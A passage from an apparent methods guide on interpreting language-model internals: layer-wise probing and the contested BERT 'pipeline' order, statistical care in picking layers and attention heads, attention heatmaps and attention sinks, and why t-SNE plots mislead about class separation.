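To compare two tasks fairly, they gave both the same distribution of lengths. With E(t, c) as the expected layer of task *t* at context length *c*, the matched difference between tasks 1 and 2 is

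Σ [E(2, c) − E(1, c)] · P(c | task 1)

where the sum runs over all ranges of context length and P(c | task 1) is the share of task 1's examples in each. Matching changed the gap between one pair of tasks by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times as large, and shrank another gap by 86%. By choosing the lengths for each task separately, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

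The 196 rankings are only limited evidence against the pipeline, because seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings and about 96% of them remained impossible whatever the lengths. Many of the 196 also need very unusual test data. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original results but dispute the explanation. They argue that a task may have a late expected layer because its examples span many words, not because it concerns meaning. Their control is incomplete, since they sorted examples by length only at the test stage. The probes had still been trained on the original mixtures, and may have been worse at long examples because they had seen few of them.

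The same ambiguity could arise in a study of style. A hedge like *rather* is a single word, while a habit of delaying the main verb only shows over a long stretch of text. If a probe for hedging performs best at an earlier layer than a probe for delayed verbs, the reason may be the shorter span of text rather than the kind of stylistic feature.

### Whether the order survives statistical tests

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested the claimed order with statistics instead of judging it from plots. They began with a related study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), who had concluded that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Their ten tasks included sentence length (surface), syntactic tree depth (syntax) and tense (meaning).

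Niu and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, between each task's best layer and its supposed place in the pipeline. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. Surface features came early, but the best layers for syntax and meaning were hard to tell apart. The differences in score between layers were also small. For tense, layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

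However, this test counts tense, subject number and object number as semantic, although Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they are arguably grammatical. If three of the five "semantic" tasks test grammar, we should expect a weak separation between the groups.

The results of Tenney, Das and Pavlick depended heavily on the choice of summary. The pipeline order had a correlation of 0.933 with the expected layer but only 0.319 with the centre of gravity, which is not distinguishable from zero with eight tasks. Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer for two reasons.

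One problem with averaging layer numbers, weighted by the gain at each layer, is that the numbers only give an order. The average treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from 20 to 21, although the layers may do very different amounts of processing. It also gives more weight to gains in later layers. For example, a gain of 0.01 at layer 20 adds as much to the numerator as a gain of 0.20 at layer 1. To avoid this, one study ranked the layers of each task by their gains and correlated the ranks with depth. The result still followed the pipeline order fairly closely, with a correlation of magnitude 0.793, so the trend does not depend entirely on averaging.

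Niu and colleagues' more serious objection is that the gains for tasks at the end of the pipeline are spread over many layers. If the gains were equal at all 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5, so spreading them out is enough to raise the expected layer of a task whose gains would otherwise come early. They found that how evenly the gains were spread followed the pipeline order about as well as the expected layer did. For every task, the largest gain came in the first four layers, and for six tasks it came at layer 1.

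The evidence therefore shows only that probes for parts of speech reach nearly their best score within a few layers, while probes for coreference and relations continue to improve for much longer. It does not show that BERT finishes processing grammar before it starts processing meaning. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for such a pipeline inconclusive and suggest that BERT may instead process surface features, syntax and meaning in parallel throughout its layers.

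Adding a layer to a cumulative probe should never lower its score, because the probe can give that layer a weight near zero, but scores did fall in practice. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed this to overfitting, as did de Vries and colleagues when they saw the same thing in Dutch. These negative gains can badly distort the expected layer. If a score rises by 0.10 at layer 1 and falls by 0.05 at layer 5, the expected layer is (0.10 − 0.25) / 0.05 = −3, which is not a layer. Using the best score so far avoids negative gains, but a chance high score after the real improvement has ended still counts as a gain and makes the expected layer too deep.

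Niu and colleagues also built a probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for tokens and layers and can choose different layers for different sentences. They trained it with 20 random seeds on 12-layer BERT. The layer with the most weight varied a good deal between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks. The amount of variation also depended on the seed. In a task about swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

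The probe's choice of token was much more stable than its choice of layer. At every layer, it gave the most weight to the verb for tense and to the subject noun for subject number. At least for these tasks, it was easier to establish which word carried the information than which layer did. However, a high weight shows what the probe relied on, and BERT itself may not use the same information.

### The order in recent models

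BERT is small and old, and unlike current models, it can use later words as context. *Echoes of BERT* tested whether newer models show the same order. Version 4 of the paper (2025) analyzed eight tasks and found that early layers capture parts of speech and dependencies, middle layers capture named entities and semantic roles, and later layers capture coreference and relations. The pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 as well as in BERT.

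These broad bands resemble the order from 2019, except that named entities come after dependencies, whereas in 24-layer BERT their expected layer was lower than that of dependencies. Slobodkin and colleagues had reversed this pair by changing the lengths of the examples, so it would be unwise to read much into their order in either study.

The latest version of the paper, *Model Internal Sleuthing* by Li and Subramani, no longer includes the eight-task analysis. It covers only inflection and lexemes, with the results described in the last section. Anyone citing the paper for a pipeline in recent models therefore has to cite version 4.

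In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. They compared sentences that matched in syntax or meaning, rather than training a probe at each layer. For syntax, they paired about 2,000 sentences with others that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning, such as *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *A clever fox hid behind a bush*. For meaning, they paired each sentence with a paraphrase.

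Their measure compares neighbourhoods. For each sentence, they found the nearest other sentence in the set, then checked how near the partners of those two sentences were to each other. With N pairs, the score is

similarity = 1 − (sum of ranks in both directions) / N²

where the nearest sentence has rank 1. If the two sets of activations are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2, and the 2N ranks add up to about N², which gives a score of 0. If the nearest neighbours always correspond, the score is close to 1.

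When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, similarity between sentences with the same syntax was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly fell only at the last layer. Syntax was therefore readable at earlier layers than meaning, but it stayed readable in the central layers, where one might expect it to fade if each stage had its own layers.

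The scores here also depended on how the token vectors were combined. Averaging them removed information about word order, lowered the syntactic scores (though they stayed above 0.4) and raised the semantic ones. The high syntactic score in the first layers should also be read cautiously, because two sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech have the same kind of word in each position, and the words' starting vectors already reflect much of that. A flat curve could therefore come from word classes, without any analysis of how the words fit together.

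To check that the similarities reflected the intended properties, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the activations of many sentences with the same syntax and removed the direction of that average from each sentence's activations. This lowered a linear probe's best accuracy at identifying the sequence of parts of speech from 0.85 to 0.10. Removing the average of a sentence's translations into six languages left that accuracy unchanged, but the share of sentences whose paraphrase was among the three closest matches fell from 0.85 to 0.66. Information about syntax and meaning was therefore at least partly separable. All the sentences had ten words or fewer, so the results may not carry over to paragraphs or essays.

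*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that when activations are used as text representations, vectors from intermediate layers often do better on practical tasks than those from the final layer. This agrees with the decline in the last layers of DeepSeek-V3 and the Dutch models, and with *Where meaning lives*, where no model's average score peaked at its final layer. A plausible explanation is that the last layers mainly prepare the model's prediction. These results are a good reason not to use the last layer by default in a study of style or quality. But "intermediate" covers most of the network, and a better score on practical tasks does not show which property the middle layers make accessible.

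### Flat profiles

Some curves hardly change with depth. For example, the accuracy of the inflection probe in Pythia-6.9B rose by only 0.011 between the embedding layer and the last of 32 layers. This result supports the claim that inflection is decodable throughout the model, but the curve's highest point is not a good reason to prefer one layer.

The gain-weighted average is even less reliable in such cases, because it divides by the total gain. If the total is 0.011 and 0.005 of it (half a percentage point) is a random fluctuation at layer 30, that fluctuation alone adds (30 × 0.005) / 0.011 = 13.6 layers to the average. The researcher would therefore report a location in the middle of the model.

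A flat profile can also hide opposite changes. De Vries and colleagues found that some part-of-speech categories became easier to identify with depth and others became harder. If such changes cancel out, the average stays level even though the model reorganises the information considerably. Separate curves for each category would reveal this.

When a curve has two peaks, an average may fall in the dip between them, at a layer where the property is relatively hard to read. In Gemma3-12b, one of the smaller models that Acevedo and colleagues tested, the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and then dipped.

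### Neighbouring layers

In the example at the start of this section, property A scored 0.86 at layer 3 and 0.87 at layer 4. If these are accuracies on 1,000 test texts, each has a standard error of about 0.011, which is larger than the 0.01 difference between the two scores.

A paired comparison is more precise, because both probes classify the same texts. The difference of 0.01 means the layer-4 probe classifies ten more texts correctly. Suppose it correctly classifies 30 texts that the layer-3 probe gets wrong, and misclassifies 20 that the layer-3 probe gets right. If the two layers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 20% of the time. There is therefore little reason in these data to choose layer 4 over layer 3.

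A bootstrap extends this to all layers. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, finds the best layer, and repeats this about a thousand times. If layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 are each best in a fair share of the draws, the claim should be "layers 2 to 5". When several texts share an author or prompt, the researcher has to resample them as a group, or the range will be too narrow.

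To see how much the result depends on training, the researcher has to retrain the probes with other random seeds and preferably other training texts, because resampling the test texts does not show this. Kunz and Kuhlmann averaged each score over ten seeds, and the best layer still differed widely between models. For the rarer part-of-speech tags, it ranged from 4 to 11 out of 12.

A claim about the order of two properties needs the same treatment. The researcher can compute the difference between their locations in each bootstrap sample and see how often it changes sign. For A and B, it would also make sense to repeat this with each summary of location: the peak, the threshold and the average. If the order depends on the summary, the report should state which one it used, because "A comes before B" is too strong without that qualification.

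### Models of different depth

Layer 6 is halfway through a 12-layer model but near the start of an 80-layer one. Researchers therefore often divide the layer number by the total number of layers. The agreement between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT suggests that this can work for closely related models.

Relative depth may not work for a process that needs a fixed number of steps. Suppose a model takes two layers to combine the fragments of a word, however many layers follow. In a 12-layer model, this happens at a relative depth of 0.17, and in an 80-layer model at 0.025. By relative depth, the larger model would seem to combine fragments much earlier, although both take two layers. Reporting layer numbers along with relative depths lets readers check for this.

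Small models also limit the precision of a comparison. One layer of a 12-layer model covers as much relative depth as almost seven layers of an 80-layer model. If a study probes only every fifth layer, as Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan did, the true peak may be several layers from the reported one. Layer numbering can also cause errors, because some researchers use layer 0 for the embeddings and others use it for the first transformer layer.

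Two models of equal depth may organise their layers differently. BERTje and mBERT both have 12 layers, but de Vries and colleagues found that the mixing weights peaked earlier in mBERT in every comparison they made. They suggest that mBERT, with its many languages and larger vocabulary, may need more layers at the end to turn general information back into particular tokens. If so, the same layer number corresponds to different stages of processing in the two models. Comparing the order of several properties within each model is safer than comparing the position of one property across models.

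## Reading heatmaps of attention heads

To locate a property more precisely than by layer, researchers often study individual attention heads and present the results as one of two kinds of heatmap. A probe-score heatmap has one cell for each head in the model, coloured by how well a probe predicts the property from that head's output across many texts. It shows which heads carry information about the property. An attention-weight heatmap usually describes one head processing one text, and has a cell for each pair of tokens, coloured by how much one attends to the other. It shows which tokens the head draws on, but not what information it takes from them.

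Both pictures come from the same calculation. For each token, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every available token *j* to get the attention weights, then uses the weights to add up the values:

α(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d)

z(i) = Σ α(i, j) v(j)

Here *d* is the length of the query vector, and the sum in the first line runs over all available tokens *m*. An output matrix then converts z(i) to the size of the residual stream. An attention-weight heatmap plots the α values, while a probe-score heatmap depends on z.

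### Making a probe-score heatmap

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total, and each head's z has 128 numbers. To make a probe-score heatmap, the researcher records z for every head at a chosen token of each text, trains one probe per head, and colours each cell of a 32-by-32 grid by its probe's score. Chi and colleagues made heatmaps like this for essay scores.

The rows of the grid follow the order of the layers, but the order of heads within a layer is essentially arbitrary. Head 7 in layer 10 has no special connection with head 7 in layer 11, so a vertical streak means nothing. The colours can also mislead, because plotting software often fits the colour scale to the range between the lowest and highest scores. Scores between 0.59 and 0.61 can then look as varied as scores between 0.50 and 0.90.

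### The best of 1,024 heads

Suppose every head has a true accuracy of 0.60, and the researcher tests each probe on 600 texts. The standard error of each estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 600) = 0.02. The largest of 1,024 independent, normally distributed errors is about 3.25 standard errors on average, so the expected score of the best head is

0.60 + 3.25 × 0.02 = 0.665

The worst head would score about 0.535, and about 23 heads would score above 0.64. The heatmap would show scattered bright cells even though all the heads are equally good.

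In practice the errors are correlated, because the probes classify the same test texts and the heads in a layer all read the same residual stream. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected best score is 0.60 + 3.25 × 0.02 × √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between errors | Expected score of the best head |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 |
| 0.5 | 0.646 |
| 0.9 | 0.621 |

Correlation therefore reduces the exaggeration and makes the heads easier to compare with each other. Their general level remains as uncertain as before, because the shared part of the error still shifts all the values in the grid up or down, for example if the test texts happen to be easy.

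Real differences between heads don't remove the problem either. If the true accuracies vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors are independent, the best observed score will average about 0.692, but the true accuracy of the head that achieves it will average only about 0.646.

As with layers, the remedy is to choose the head by its validation score and report its score on separate test texts. If every head has a true score of 0.60, the chosen head's expected test score is also 0.60. The heatmap can show validation scores. A confound present in both the validation and test texts will still raise the test score.

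Even an unbiased test score doesn't show that the chosen head is better than the others, since the second-best head might have scored equally well. If the best head often changes across bootstrap samples of the validation texts, the evidence supports a claim about a group of heads or a layer, but not about one head.

### What a bright cell can mean

A head with a high probe score may only be passing on what earlier layers computed. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its output z is close to a linear function of that token's activation as it enters the layer (after the usual rescaling). Any linear probe that works on z could then be converted into one that works on the incoming activation. A bright cell at layer 20 may therefore show a property that an MLP computed at layer 3.

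A head can compute a new property by combining information from several tokens. For example, it could average over a paragraph to compute the share of hedging words, which no single word's starting vector contains. To tell whether a head computed a property or only copied it from another token, the researcher can probe the residual stream entering the layer, both at the tokens the head attends to and at the token that receives its output.

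If hundreds of cells are bright, the information is probably redundant. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so once a property is easy to read there, many heads can copy it. Removing one of them may have little effect on the model's output. A property may also be present when no cell is bright, because several heads may each carry part of it. A probe trained on their joined outputs could detect the property.

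Li and Subramani compared how well a word's lexeme and inflection could be predicted from attention outputs and from the residual stream. In the middle layers, accuracy for lexemes was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 with attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 with the stream. Accuracy for inflection was high with both (0.7 to 1.0), but the stream did better at nearly every depth. Selectivity for inflection reached 0.4 to 0.5 with both.

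Li and Subramani averaged the activations of all the heads in each layer before training the probes, so this comparison doesn't show that individual heads lack the information. Each head has its own value matrix, so the first number in one head's output has no fixed relation to the first number in another's. Averaging the outputs could obscure information that a probe on a single head would find.

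### Making an attention-weight heatmap

An attention-weight heatmap is easiest to understand one row at a time. Suppose a left-to-right model processes *The letters were*, preceded by the special token that many models place at the start of a text. One head might compute these weights for *were*:

| Token attended to | Score, q·k/√d | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 3 | 20.1 | 0.68 |
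| *The* | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| *letters* | 2 | 7.4 | 0.25 |
| *were* | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The last column becomes the row for *were* in the heatmap. Each row sums to one, apart from rounding. In a left-to-right model the cells above the diagonal are empty, because no token can attend to a later one. Some programs instead draw lines of varying thickness between two copies of the text. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this as another way of displaying the same matrix.

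If a word consists of several tokens, the researcher has to combine their cells. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) added up the attention a word's tokens received and averaged the attention they gave, so that every row still summed to one.

### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues studied the 144 heads of base BERT, and their results encouraged many researchers to look for grammar in attention. They treated each head as a classifier that needed no training. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. They compared these predictions with the grammatical links in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The baseline for each relation always chose the word at whichever fixed distance worked best, such as the next word.

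| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun (*the letter*) | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object (*wrote letters*) | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and object (*from my aunt*) | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and subject (*letters were*) | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun and modifying noun (*kitchen table*) | 70.4% | 70.2% |

The large gaps are too big to come from luck in picking the best of 144 heads, but the gap of 0.2 points for modifying nouns is no evidence of a specialised head. Clark and colleagues also found a head that chose an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a word-matching baseline and 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

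No single head was good at finding syntactic links overall. The best one found 34.5% of them, against 26.3% for a baseline that always chose the next word. A probe that combined the attention weights of all the heads with fixed word vectors found 77%, so information about syntax was spread over many heads. These results show that some attention patterns match grammatical relations, but showing that BERT uses them to analyse grammar would require an intervention.

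### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had often used attention weights to make a stronger claim, that the words with the highest weights explain a model's prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this claim on tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting diabetes in hospital records. Most of the models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text word by word, with a single attention module on top.

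They first checked whether the attention weights agreed with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in the word, and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. The rank correlations were mostly weak. For film reviews, they were about 0.37 with sensitivity and 0.30 with deletion. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation with sensitivity was about 0.65.

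Next, they kept a trained model fixed and shuffled its attention weights among the words. The prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. For one negative review, the original heatmap highlighted *waste* and the alternative highlighted *was*, but the model gave the same score with both. The main exception was records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence and changing the weights changed the prediction.

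Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to a single score, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

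Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four experiments. In the first, they trained models that had to give every word equal weight. On two news datasets, these models did almost as well as models with learned attention, so results on those datasets could not show whether attention explains predictions. In the second, they retrained the original models with eight random seeds to measure how much the attention weights vary with the seed alone. The weights were quite stable for short film reviews but varied considerably for records of patients without diabetes.

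The third experiment tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that processes each word without its context, and imposed different attention weights on it. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
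|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The fourth experiment produced the adversarial weights by training complete models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. The models could do this, but their weights usually couldn't differ from the originals as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. In three of the four tasks, the adversarial weights were also much less useful to the simple classifier.

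Learned attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that different weights can support the same predictions, and they caution against treating a heatmap as the only faithful account of a decision. They distinguish a faithful explanation, which describes how the model reached its output, from a plausible one, which only has to make sense to a reader. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps increased people's trust and reliance, using only tasks where the weights agree well with other measures of importance. They concluded that the maps don't work as explanations even on these tasks, but a faithful explanation could also fail to increase trust and reliance.

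The 2019 experiments didn't use transformers, but one of their lessons probably applies to them. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were weak because the LSTM's vector for each word also contains information from the surrounding words. The same is true in a transformer after the first layer. A high weight on *letters* at layer 20 is a weight on whatever the stream contains at that position, which may include much more than the word.

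### Attention to uninformative tokens

In the example above, *were* gave 68% of its attention to the start token, which has no meaning of its own. This pattern is very common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that receives disproportionate attention but contributes little information. It reports sinks in BERT, current language models and image models.

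Clark and colleagues had already described the pattern in BERT. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, although an even spread would have given it about 1/64. The separator gave more than 90% of its own attention to separators, which is evidence against the idea that it collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators had little effect on BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when the head's usual function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator.

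Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a token can receive so much attention and contribute so little. If f(j) is the value of token *j* after the output matrix, the head adds this to the stream of token *i*:

y(i) = Σ α(i, j) f(j)

The contribution of token *j* depends on both its attention weight α(i, j) and the length of the vector f(j), so they measured ‖α(i, j) f(j)‖. If the vectors for the start token, *The*, *letters* and *were* in the example have lengths of 0.1, 1, 2 and 1, the contributions are 0.07, 0.03, 0.50 and 0.03. *Letters* contributes most, although the start token has the brightest cell.

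After this correction, separators and punctuation generally contributed little in BERT. Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), but ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). More frequent words also had shorter vectors, but they didn't receive less attention. An uncorrected heatmap may therefore exaggerate the role of words like *the* and *of*, which matter in studies of style.

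The corrected heatmap still doesn't show what information a token contributes. Two long vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel out when the head adds them.

In left-to-right models, the sink is usually the first token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that this token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, averaged over layers and heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the average weight on the first token was above 0.8 for 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

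The sink depends little on the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a looser threshold of 0.3 and found a sink in 99% of Llama 3 8B's heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were also much shorter than those of other tokens, so, as in BERT, the token receives a high weight but contributes little.

Attention sinks form partly because attention weights must sum to one, so a head can't give every token a low weight. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters without this constraint, no sinks appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that standard attention must form a sink to solve a simple task in which the model should act only after a trigger. A model without the constraint solved the same task with almost no attention to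 the first token.

Barbero and colleagues describe a real head that works like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it; otherwise it attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream substantially when it attends to an apostrophe and very little when it attends to the start token. On a text without apostrophes, its heatmap would show only one bright column, and a reader could not infer the head's function from it.

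They argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. When they changed a single word in a prompt, such as *greatest* to *best*, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the start token. The start token also matters when extracting activations for probes. In a small model trained with the start token always in first place, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so activations collected without it would have come from a model that predicted text very poorly.

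Sinks may not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument, based on an analysis of models that process images and text, that the sink contains structured, global information that affects the output. The sink is also not always the first token. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), it can move from step to step in diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly revising it. Some newer models use gated attention, which scales the output of attention according to the input. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), gating suppressed the first-token sink that otherwise developed in the middle and late layers. The heatmaps of two models may therefore differ because of their attention mechanisms rather than how they process the text.

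Some researchers delete the sink's column and rescale the other weights to sum to one. In the example, this raises the weight of *letters* from 0.25 to 0.79. But if a head gives 99% of its attention to the sink, rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 100 and can make a negligible pattern look striking. Measuring the length of each contribution avoids this problem.

Sinks can affect probe-score heatmaps too. A head that attends almost entirely to the start token produces nearly the same small output for every text. Standardising that output enlarges its slight variations, and the probe may predict the property from them. The head's cell will then be bright even though the head adds almost nothing to the stream. Comparing the size of each head's unstandardised output with that of the stream would reveal such cases.

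## Reading t-SNE plots of activations

Papers about activations often include a scatterplot with one point per text, coloured by label. Many of these plots are made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method, which is designed to keep near neighbours near each other. It does not reliably preserve anything else, including how well two classes separate. If formal and informal texts form separate clusters in a t-SNE plot, that alone does not show that the layer separates the two styles.

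### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE converts the distances between activations into probabilities, does the same for the distances between the corresponding points on the plot, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

For each text *i* with activation x(i), it first gives every other text *j* a probability of being a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖x(i) − x(j)‖² / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−‖x(i) − x(k)‖² / 2σ(i)²)

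The sum runs over all texts *k* other than *i*. The width σ(i) controls how fast the probability falls with distance. Researchers set it indirectly, by choosing a perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H(i), with H(i) = −Σ p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i)

At a perplexity of 30, the probabilities are as spread out as they would be over 30 equally likely neighbours. The algorithm finds the σ(i) that gives each text this perplexity, so σ(i) is small where texts are crowded together and large where they are sparse. It then combines the two directions for each pair, where *n* is the number of texts:

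p(i, j) = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n

For points y(i) and y(j) in the plane, the probabilities follow a different formula, in which the sum runs over all pairs of points:

q(i, j) = (1 + ‖y(i) − y(j)‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖y(k) − y(l)‖²)⁻¹

This formula comes from Student's t-distribution, which gives t-SNE its "t". Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it for its heavy tails, meaning that it falls slowly at large distances, because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. For example, eleven points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. For their similarity to be 1% of the maximum, two points must be 9.9 units apart with 1/(1 + d²), compared with 2.1 units with exp(−d²). The heavy tails therefore push moderately distant texts far apart in the plot and open up gaps between clusters.

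Starting from random positions, the algorithm moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

C = Σ p(i, j) log [p(i, j) / q(i, j)]

Drawing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to the loss, because p is large and q is small, while drawing two distant texts close together adds little. The labels don't affect the positions, since the researcher adds the colours afterwards.

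A t-SNE plot may not preserve even which points are neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that in many cases no method can preserve a dataset's neighbourhood structure in a small, fixed number of dimensions.

### Cluster size, distance and noise

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, demonstrated several false readings with artificial data whose structure they knew.

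"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" tests the method on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other. They look about the same size in the t-SNE plots because the method adapts σ(i), the width of the Gaussian kernel around point i, to the local density. A tight cluster of formal texts in a t-SNE plot is therefore no evidence that formal texts vary less than informal ones.

"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" also plots three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the plot showed these distances well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested showed the distances well, so no one setting can be relied on for reading distances between clusters.

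They also plotted 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to contain distinct clusters, although the data had none. At 30, the points were spread fairly evenly. Five runs of t-SNE on points arranged in a knot gave several different shapes at a perplexity of 2, but the same shape at 50, apart from rotation and reflection.

Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended perplexities between 5 and 50 and said the results were fairly robust to the choice. The examples with three clusters show that the plot can change within that range.

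### Why a plot cannot show how well clusters separate

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a plot with well-separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged.

Suppose the squared distance between two texts is 1 if they belong to the same cluster and 4 if they don't. Adding 96 to each squared distance gives a second dataset, with values of 97 and 100. The extra factor exp(−96 / 2σ²) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula for p(j | i), so the two datasets have the same t-SNE plots. But the distances are 1 and 2 in the first dataset and 9.85 and 10 in the second. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, falls from 0.5 to 0.015. Here it equals (b − a)/b, where *a* is a text's average distance to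 its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the other.

This property of t-SNE can also be useful. Random noise spread over thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely removes that amount. The plot may then show a real grouping, but not how strong that grouping is.

Bergam and colleagues also showed that one extra point can hide real clusters. They drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. They then added a point at the centre of the data. In so many dimensions, most points were closer to the centre than to any other point, so the new point became their nearest neighbour and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In a test on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 such points halved the plot's silhouette score.

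Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers, such as one essay in a very unusual style. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as suitable, partly because people did well at this task in a user study. Bergam and colleagues advise against it. They proved that a t-SNE plot can't show an extreme outlier at its true relative distance, and in a sample of financial transactions t-SNE mixed fraudulent users in with the rest. An isolated point is worth checking, but the data may contain outliers even if the plot shows no isolated points.

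Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE unsuitable for judging how well labelled classes separate, which is what plots of activations are usually used for. They reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, 75 of which used t-SNE, and found that such misuse continued after Wattenberg and colleagues published their guide.

### A separable property that the plot hides

A linear probe can identify a property perfectly even if the property has almost no effect on the distances between texts. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is +1 for every formal text and −1 for every informal one. A probe that uses only this coordinate is always right. The other 4,095 coordinates reflect topic, length and everything else.

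The table compares a formal article about football with four other texts. A difference in style adds (1 − (−1))² = 4 to the squared distance. With 2σ² = 10, the perplexity is 2.0.

| Other text | From style | From everything else | Total squared distance | Neighbour probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, football, similar length | 4 | 60 | 64 | 0.78 |
| Formal, football, much longer | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0.16 |
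| Informal, gardening | 4 | 90 | 94 | 0.04 |
| Formal, gardening | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 |

The informal texts receive 82% of the probability, so t-SNE will tend to place the article near informal texts. If the same happens throughout the dataset, the colours will be mixed even though the probe classifies every text correctly.

Style is invisible here because the other contributions vary between 60 and 100, which swamps a difference of 4. If everything else contributed exactly 80 to each distance, the 80 would cancel out and the styles could form two clean clusters.

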